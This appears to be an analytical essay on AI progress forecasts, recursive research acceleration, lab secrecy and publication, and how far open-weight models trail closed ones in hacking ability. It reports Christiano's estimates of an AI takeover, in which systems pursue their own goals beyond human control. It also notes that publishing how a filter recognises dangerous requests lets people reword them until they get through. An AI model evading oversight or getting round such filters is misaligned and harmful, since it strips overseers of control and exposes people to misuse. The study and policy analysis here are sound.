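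Todd himself greatly underestimated progress. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

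Forecasters had done better the year before. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most tests. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. But on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the forecast was 20 points too low.

Progress may still have been smooth. Todd attributes many of his errors to misreading a steady trend. He had expected the faster growth since 2024 to fall partway back to the old rate, and he hadn't appreciated that on an exponential curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. But a smooth curve doesn't make a government better prepared if it expected a capability in 2030 and got it in 2026. The gradualist argument depends on people predicting the trend well enough to act on it, and in 2026 most didn't.

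### Whether society changes more slowly than the models

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow change. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion, which is how people and organisations come to use them. Diffusion can go only as fast as organisations change their habits, staff and rules, and it is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. In one of their examples, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's effects on the economy to take decades too, however quickly the models improved on tests.

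Scott Alexander replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already using chatbots at work, including in medicine and law, without waiting for their institutions to adapt. Todd's figures suggest that adoption has been quicker than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. But Todd also finds no large effect on output or employment so far, as he and most others had predicted. In November 2026, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

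Slow diffusion gives hospitals and schools time to adapt. It offers less protection from harms that don't require many people to use AI. A criminal can use a downloaded model without retraining a workforce or waiting for a regulator, and an AI company can use its models to build better ones before the rest of the economy adopts them.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Between August and October 2026, METR examined whether progress at Anthropic had sped up, using internal performance data, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from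 other labs. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already fast, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes.

The main question now is whether each increase in research speed makes the next one come sooner. Suppose each stage of progress doubles the speed of research, and the first stage takes 12 months. If every stage requires the same amount of work, the second takes six months, the third three months, and the fourth six weeks. All later stages together would take no more than another six weeks. But if each stage requires twice as much work as the one before, the extra work cancels the extra speed and every stage takes 12 months.

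Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and extra AI workers may have to wait for it. Since research has already sped up about twofold, Davidson rules out the strongest version of the argument that compute is a bottleneck, but he thinks a shortage could still slow progress later.

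In the runaway case above, progress would be smooth, with each stage following from the last, but it would happen too fast for anyone outside the company to do much.

### What smooth progress guarantees

Christiano no longer seems to expect plenty of time. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and a risk of takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

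He could believe this and still expect smooth progress, since control may fail during smooth progress as well as after a jump. But his new forecast fits badly with his old definition. World output is still growing far too slowly to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output in a single year soon afterwards, that would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's own test.

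If progress stays smooth, there will be a slightly weaker AI before each dangerous one. Researchers can study the weaker AI, and governments can ask what the next one will be able to do. But they need access to the weaker AI, they have to test the right abilities, and they need enough time to act on what they learn before the dangerous one arrives.

Even when progress is smooth, a developer that stays the same number of months behind the leader falls further behind in ability as progress speeds up. Suppose the delay is always three months, roughly what Raschka found for the best open-weight model. When METR's horizon doubled every seven months, the leader's AI could handle tasks about 1.3 times as long as the other developer's AI could. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the ratio is about 1.8, and with a doubling every month it would be eight.

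### Whether openness prevents hidden leads

Secrecy can make steady progress look like a jump to people outside a lab. If a lab improves its AI a little every week but releases nothing for six months, then at the current rate measured by METR, the public would see the length of tasks AI can complete triple in a day. Publishing along the way would spread that change out and help rivals keep up.

Anthropic seems to agree that information would help its rivals. It had the right to remove confidential material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a smaller gap between what insiders and the public knew. In August Anthropic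 announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher.

But if the removed material would speed up other developers, publishing it would narrow Anthropic's lead by making everyone else faster. Progress would become more even, but probably also faster. Publishing also wouldn't remove a lead that came from having more compute, since a rival could read about an experiment and still lack the compute to run it.

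A company can reveal that it has a lead without revealing how it got it. METR published its main conclusion, that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast, even though most of the supporting evidence stayed secret. This kind of disclosure removes some of the surprise for governments and the public, who can prepare for what they know about, without helping the company's rivals catch up.

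## What publishing research gives to others

If publishing research makes progress more even but also faster, it supports one premise of the gradualist argument but weakens another, because faster progress gives defenders and lawmakers less time to respond to each step.

### Whether openness speeds up AI

One person's use of an algorithm doesn't stop others from using it. Bostrom therefore expected publication to spread existing methods quickly and cheaply, but he thought the immediate effect would be small because so much AI research was already public in 2017.

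The longer-term effect depends on who funds further research. A company that spends $100 million developing a better method hopes to earn the money back while its rivals lack that method. If they can read about it on the first day, the company will probably earn less, so it has less reason to fund more research. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have described a trade-off in which monopoly raises the prices of existing products, but its profits reward firms for inventing new ones.

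Bostrom concluded that the effect of openness depends on whether one lab chooses it or a general rule imposes it on every lab. If one lab gives its work away for altruistic reasons, the others can build on it and still profit from their own secrets, so progress probably speeds up. But he also cites a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which free inventions can drive out so much commercial research that growth falls.

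A law or professional norm that pushed every lab to publish would reduce the labs' expected profits, so investment might fall. But labs would also waste less effort rediscovering each other's results. Suppose ten labs each spend $100 million a year on research, and secrecy means that half of the work duplicates another lab's. Together they get $500 million worth of new results. If a publication rule cut duplication to a tenth of the work, they could reduce their total spending from $1 billion to about $560 million without slowing progress. Nobody knows the real figures, and Bostrom did not think theory could settle whether such a rule would speed up or slow down AI development.

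Companies also have reasons to do research even when they can't keep the results to themselves. Copying takes time, so the inventor gets a head start. A lab that does no research of its own may also struggle to understand other people's. A company may also own something that becomes more valuable when an idea spreads. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that finds a way to extract ore it couldn't reach before, and profits from its own ore even if other mining companies copy the technique. In AI, a company that owns data centres or sells chips is in a similar position.

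Researchers like to publish because it shows other employers what they can do. That is why Sutskever thought sharing helped with hiring. According to Semafor, big technology companies spent about a decade attracting academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing.

If openness speeds up AI development, it may not speed up all the work equally. Bostrom expected safety research to be fairly open in any case, so a general move towards openness would mostly help the rest of the field and leave safety researchers less time to finish. He considered this effect weak compared with the tighter race that openness might cause.

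### Open now and closed later

In 2016, Sutskever planned to share research early and stop as advanced AI came closer. Bostrom saw the sense in this. If dangerous AI is still many years away, the methods a lab publishes now would probably reach every serious developer by then anyway. Publishing them early brings the benefits of sharing without giving up much of the lead the lab might need later to slow down and test its system.

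Ideas spread even when nobody publishes them, because researchers change jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, had left for Anthropic. A company can forbid departing researchers to take files, but they will still remember which experiments failed.

What a lab gives away by publishing depends on how long it could otherwise have kept its methods secret. If a method would leak within a year anyway, publishing it gives it to rivals at most a year early. But a year matters more than it used to, because AI now improves faster. A lab that keeps publishing until dangerous AI looks two years away may already have published methods that its rivals can use at the critical time.

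Rivals have less reason to rush when they expect to share in the benefits of advanced AI even if they lose the race. A lab might publish its work to reassure them, but as Bostrom pointed out, this isn't a credible promise to share later if the lab can stop publishing whenever it likes. Within a month of OpenAI's launch, its leaders agreed among themselves to become less open, so any rival that had slowed down because of the launch announcement would have made a mistake.

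Labs could make firmer promises without publishing their methods. Bostrom suggested that they own shares in one another or set up joint research ventures, so that each would profit if another succeeded. That would give them a reason to cooperate even after they stopped sharing research.

### The release of GPT-2 and the comparison with software flaws

OpenAI first withheld part of its work for safety reasons in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 but did not release the weights of the larger versions. It feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program often warn its maker before telling the public.

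Two master's students at Brown University soon trained and published their own version of GPT-2, to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code so that others could study the threat and build defences. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised OpenAI's delay, saying such models weren't dangerous. When his own team later released one, he said that they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access. OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. We can't tell from this whether the delay helped, since the model may have been harmless anyway.

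Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, tell this story and argue that both sides had borrowed too much from computer security. They set out the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders.

An attacker benefits from published research only if they couldn't have made the discovery themselves but can use it once they read about it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what a lab publishes. A scientific insight mostly helps skilled people who had nearly found it themselves. Code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and weights help those who couldn't afford to train the model.

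Publishing a discovery helps defenders only if they didn't already know about the danger, a defence exists, and people can afford to put it in place. Whether these conditions hold varies a great deal between the cases in the paper.

| What a researcher publishes | Defence | What it takes to spread the defence |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch, often ready within weeks | An automatic update |
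| A way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key | Locks without a master key | Replacing the locks by hand, building by building |
| A method for enriching uranium | Nothing adequate against a nuclear bomb | Not applicable |
| A way to imitate someone's voice | Other proof of identity, or software that detects fakes | New habits for everyone who uses a phone, or monitoring of calls |

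The last case is typical of the AI misuse that worried Shevlane and Dafoe. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. A detector that anyone can download may help an attacker choose which fakes to send. When Grover's developers used a detector to filter out the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

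They concluded, tentatively, that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out accidents and the wider benefits of science, so a paper could still be worth publishing even if it helped attackers more than defenders. They rejected the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result, because if every researcher reasons this way, all of them publish. They thought each researcher should ask what rule the whole field ought to follow.

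Hacking has since become one of the main worries about AI, but the comparison with software flaws fits it less well than it first seems. Defenders can patch programs, but a paper on how to train a better hacking model helps its readers find many flaws, and each needs its own patch. Whether attackers or defenders make better use of such models is a separate question from who can build one after reading the paper.

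### How far knowledge goes without compute

The Brown students could rebuild GPT-2 because they could get enough compute to train it. Few people could get enough to rebuild a leading 2026 model, however much its developer published. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander gives this as the reason he is less worried about openness than he was in 2015. He writes that he and other early critics "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They imagined advanced AI would be an algorithm, and that anyone who got hold of it could set up their own frontier lab. He now thinks people who download an open-weight model can use it but not improve on it.

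Sutskever and Hibbard had both taken hardware into account in 2016, but neither thought that it settled whether research should be open.

The compute needed at the frontier is still growing. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. The *AI Index* counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, and universities produced one on their own. University researchers can read the same papers as everyone else, so published knowledge alone clearly isn't enough to produce such models, though these researchers also lack whatever the companies keep secret.

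But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the price of any given level of ability has fallen every year. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model from Ai2. It does about as well on several tests as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many weights. Ai2 achieved this by removing duplicates from the training data and choosing the rest more carefully. Anyone can copy that kind of improvement once they know how it works.

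The Chinese company DeepSeek has published some of the most useful descriptions of training methods. Its technical report on the model DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million at rental prices for the chips. That figure excluded earlier experiments, some of which a newcomer can skip by reading the report. A month later DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and explained how it had trained the model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Other developers could then try the same method on any open-weight model they had the compute to train.

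People can improve on an open-weight model, especially when somebody has published a method, so Alexander's claim that they can't is too strong. But they are unlikely to reach the frontier this way. Suppose a leading model costs $90 million to train, and the cost of matching it falls by two thirds each year. After two years an outsider can match it for $10 million. If the leader has quadrupled its spending each year, its new model will by then cost $1.44 billion. The outsider can afford abilities it couldn't before, including any dangerous ones, but it falls further behind the leader in spending.

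Publishing frontier research therefore mostly helps companies and governments that already have large data centres. If a new method halves the compute needed for a training run, every developer that reads about it can do twice as much with the machines it has. This could be worth billions of dollars to a rival lab, but it gives little to a criminal with one computer. Publication is thus less likely to enable misuse than the early critics feared, but their worry about a race still stands. Anyone acting like Dr. Amoral in Alexander's old story would now need a data centre, and some of the people who might do so already have one.

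Bostrom noted in 2017 that compute and data would matter more if everyone had the same algorithms. He thought this would favour those already rich and powerful, unless the world already had enough computers and only an idea was missing. In that case, if groups kept their research secret, each would have to make all the necessary discoveries itself, which favours large teams. If everyone else published, a small group could build on their work and would need only the last discovery. Alexander's reason for worrying less would no longer apply if somebody found an algorithm that made very advanced AI possible on ordinary hardware.

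### Whether leading labs publish less

Leading labs have become more secretive about their most commercially important work. Semafor reported in early 2024 that top AI companies were asking employees to keep their advances secret, and in some cases to stop publishing, after ChatGPT's success intensified competition.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had new rules for publishing research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes part of the article. DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the design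 behind almost all of today's language models, including those of Google's competitors.

Six months is a long delay at the current pace. DeepMind imposed it to stay competitive, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). So the labs have moved from open to closed, as Sutskever planned, but this is weak evidence that safety is their reason. They would probably withhold a profitable discovery even if it were harmless, and might publish a dangerous one if it had no commercial value.

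Companies also release fewer details about their models. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and only four had open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters or the amount of training data for several of their largest models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, also found a decline. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. But companies that wrote their own reports for the index and worked closely with its staff scored much higher, so part of the fall may reflect less effort put into reporting.

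Academic publishing, by contrast, has become more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, while the yearly number of papers grew tenfold. These figures cover only published papers. If a company stops submitting its best work, the sample will not include that work, and the percentage may even rise.

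There is some sign that companies are withdrawing from published research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of AI papers rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020 and has since fallen by 14%, which would leave it near 10%. The drop is small, and companies may be funding more papers than before if the total number of AI papers has grown enough to offset it. Labs still publish a great deal, but detailed information about how to build the best models has become scarcer, and outsiders cannot count the papers that companies decided not to write.

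### Sharing safety research

Even people who want to keep other research secret usually want labs to share their safety methods. Bostrom, one of them, argued that a lab can easily fool itself about safety, because it gets less objective feedback on whether a system is safe than on whether it works. If the lab publishes its methods, outsiders may notice problems the developers missed.

Krakovna suggested that a developer could publish the code that defines its AI's goal and keep back the code that makes the AI good at achieving it. The public could then judge whether the goal was acceptable without learning how to build the system. For a language model, the developer might publish its rules for scoring answers during training.

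Some safety methods also make AI more capable, however, and one of them helped create the present race. Christiano and other safety researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback to get AI to do what people want. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. OpenAI used the same technique for ChatGPT, whose success led companies to publish less.

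It's hard to say whether the researchers should have kept the method secret. A model that follows instructions is safer in some ways and also sells better, so competitors had good reason to look for a similar method and would probably have found one. The case for sharing is much clearer when a safety method makes a model slower or more expensive, because rivals gain little commercially from reading about it and are unlikely to develop it themselves.

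Publishing can also weaken a safety method. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that attackers can learn from a defence, such as Grover's detector. If a developer explains exactly how it recognises dangerous requests, people can reword them until they get through. Shevlane and Dafoe suggested circulating some knowledge and tools only among researchers, which would let several labs use a detector without giving it to the people it is meant to catch.

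Test results are harder to share because they may reveal how a company builds its models. Anthropic gave this reason for removing much of METR's evidence about the speed of its research. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. Some of those secrets may be real, and publishing them would help rivals. But a company that decides for itself what counts as a trade secret can also withhold results that make its models look unsafe.

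## How far open models trail closed ones, and what the delay buys

The third premise of the gradualist argument is that defences and laws catch up with each advance before the next one spreads. The strongest hacking models have so far been closed. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, attackers can use that model without the developer's filters and bans. The *open-closed lag* is the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. The UK's AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare.

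### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure the lag by giving open and closed models the same tests and finding the first closed model that scored at least as well as a given open one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 337 on the index of general ability that Raschka used. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out. Lags measured on release day therefore understate the average lag.

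Release-day lags vary a lot. Raschka puts them at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and, in 2026, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

A short lag can also coincide with a large difference in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which scored 51 points on a similar index, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model already had 60 points.

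Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the lag averaged four months across every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Because test scores contain some error, they treated an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was clearly better. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months. Epoch AI, the research group that published their work, had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

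Models aren't all evaluated on the same tests, which makes it hard to compare them over several years. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) therefore estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, using the values that best fit all the results. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. On the scale of CAISI's charts, a model 400 points stronger has ten times the odds of success, so it would solve about 91% of the time a task that the weaker model solves half the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied this method to 35 models and 15 sets of tests. It rated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

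The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 93%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 42% and 80%. Edwards and Emberson think developers of open models may tune them harder for public tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months could be closer to eight. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because people who run them often rely on outside companies to host the open models, and a poorly hosted model may do worse than it should.

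Closed developers also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the lag behind the best model in existence is longer than outsiders can measure. This extra time doesn't help defenders unless the developer lets them use the unreleased model.

### Hacking skill in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AISI published its first measurement of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking, on 70 short tasks such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website. Eighteen of the tasks needed only a technical background, and eight needed at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task.

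At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran each model ten times on its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro evidently lagged by more than seven months on this test, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best hacking models even when new. From GLM-5.2's results, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

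The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts make up for random failures, but they don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

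AISI gave several reasons for caution. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had only a few such networks, so it trusted those results less than those from the 70 short tasks. It also hadn't tried to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated their abilities. Its comparisons couldn't show whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

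CAISI's tests agreed with AISI's, finding GLM-5.2 as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot released its weights, and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used the network attack and ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. ExploitBench gives the model the flawed software and the official fix, and scores how far it gets towards an exploit, a working method of attack.

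| | ExploitBench score | Flaws that gave full control | Average steps completed in the network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
| Leading US models | 76% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it and gave it initial access. They had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure those models' full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them than the table suggests.

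### GLM-5.3 and the jumps of April

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2, and released the weights later. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. CAISI had measured 57% for Mythos Preview. Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently, but the open model seems to have come close to Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it.

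Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They wrote in late September that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to do five months earlier. Anthropic sells closed models and may gain if governments come to distrust open ones, but Epoch AI's estimate is close to theirs. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) counts those months back from October to March or April, around the time Mythos Preview appeared. Much of the difference between the two estimates may therefore come from the end date each group used.

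Open models soon caught up after the jump in April. By the autumn, people could download a model with the ability that had prompted international warnings in the spring.

### Why the lag differs between tasks

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5, a newer closed model from Anthropic, at finding software flaws but clearly trailed it at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. An exploit needs many steps that all work, so small differences in reliability matter much more than in finding a flaw, which may take one good idea. That may also be why GLM-5.2 did worse on the network attack than on the short tasks in AISI's tests.

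A test also stops showing a lag once all good models score about the same, as on GPQA Diamond. Developers put more effort into some skills than others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture, a skill that probably earns developers less than programming does.

Two models with similar lags can differ greatly in usefulness. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, while Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs for which companies pay Anthropic. Likewise, a three-month lag mattered little for misuse when the best closed model couldn't carry out an attack either.

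### What sets the lag

Developers that follow the frontier can reach the same level with much less compute. In Edwards and Emberson's data, training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index and used about 11 times as much compute. Grok 4, from July 2025, scored slightly lower and used about 86 times as much. Epoch AI marks its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but even if they are several times too high, Moonshot matched models about half a year old with much less compute.

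More chips might still shorten the lag, because they let a developer run more experiments and train larger models. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to American export controls.

Followers save compute partly by using others' published methods, such as DeepSeek's recipe for training reasoning models, and partly through their own skill. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's hacking ability emerged in post-training, the stage after the initial training on text. A developer can repeat that stage on a model it already has, so abilities can rise quickly between large training runs. The simplest explanation for the model's results, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects in *GLM-5.3* (2026), is that Z.ai is very good at its job. People there have worked on the GLM models since 2021, longer than almost anyone else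 has on a single line of models.

People disagree about how much distillation contributes. Kratsios has also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the results of the joint test of Kimi K3 fit this accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would get plenty of general knowledge and programming but few examples of attacks. That would explain why Kimi K3 came close to the best models on general tests but did badly on ExploitBench.

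But Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking, and Z.ai's models don't show the same pattern. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2 was four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall, whereas The Decoder's explanation predicts that a distilled model would be further behind at hacking. Anthropic had also given only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai probably didn't teach GLM-5.3 to build exploits mainly by copying that model's answers. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that a small Qwen model, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, regularly beat Opus 4.6 in some security tests. Distillation alone would rarely make a model better than the one it copies. But those tests cover only a few situations, and a developer can improve a distilled model with its own training.

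How followers catch up affects what closed developers can do about the lag. If followers depend mainly on distillation, a closed developer can lengthen the lag by detecting customers who copy answers in bulk, or by restricting who may use its best model. If they depend mainly on skill and published methods, these measures will gain little time. Distillation can shorten the lag but not remove it, because followers can't distil a model until they have access to it.

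### How much time defenders need

Suppose a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw, and an open-weight model can do the same five months later. Defenders get the closed model on the first day. They need seven months in total, with two to find the flaws in their software, two to write patches, and three to get everyone to install them. For the last two months, attackers can use the open model against software that hasn't been patched.

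The period of exposure is the repair time minus the lag, or zero if the repairs are finished first. The table gives it in months for other values.

| Lag | Repairs take 4 months | Repairs take 7 months | Repairs take 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 months | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 8 months | 0 | 0 | 4 |

AISI's earlier estimate of the lag, six to ten months, has a midpoint of 8 months, and its newer estimate, four to seven months, has a midpoint of 5.5. If repairs take seven months, defenders would have finished a month before open models caught up at the old lag, but would be exposed for six weeks at the new one.

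The example assumes that every defender can start at once, but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to defenders it trusted, through its Project Glasswing programme. An organisation that got access to a similar model three months later would finish its repairs in month 10 and be exposed for five months instead of two.

Five months is also too short for most legislatures to draft and pass a law on a new AI ability, let alone set up an agency to enforce it. So laws would have to be in place beforehand and apply to abilities that no model yet has.

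### Finding, writing and installing repairs

Defenders have been quick to find flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that the Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 in important software. But not every suspicious result is a real flaw, so somebody has to check them. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) mentions that the researchers behind CyberGym collected 759 crashes and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws from them by hand.

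A well-staffed organisation can also fix security bugs quickly. Mozilla fixed 423 in its Firefox browser in April 2026, after it got access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits both the better models and its own improved techniques for directing them and filtering out false alarms.

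Most software doesn't have a team like Mozilla's. Suppose an AI finds 100 flaws in the code of a small project whose volunteers can repair ten a month. If an open-weight model that can find the same flaws is released five months later, 50 of them will still be unrepaired.

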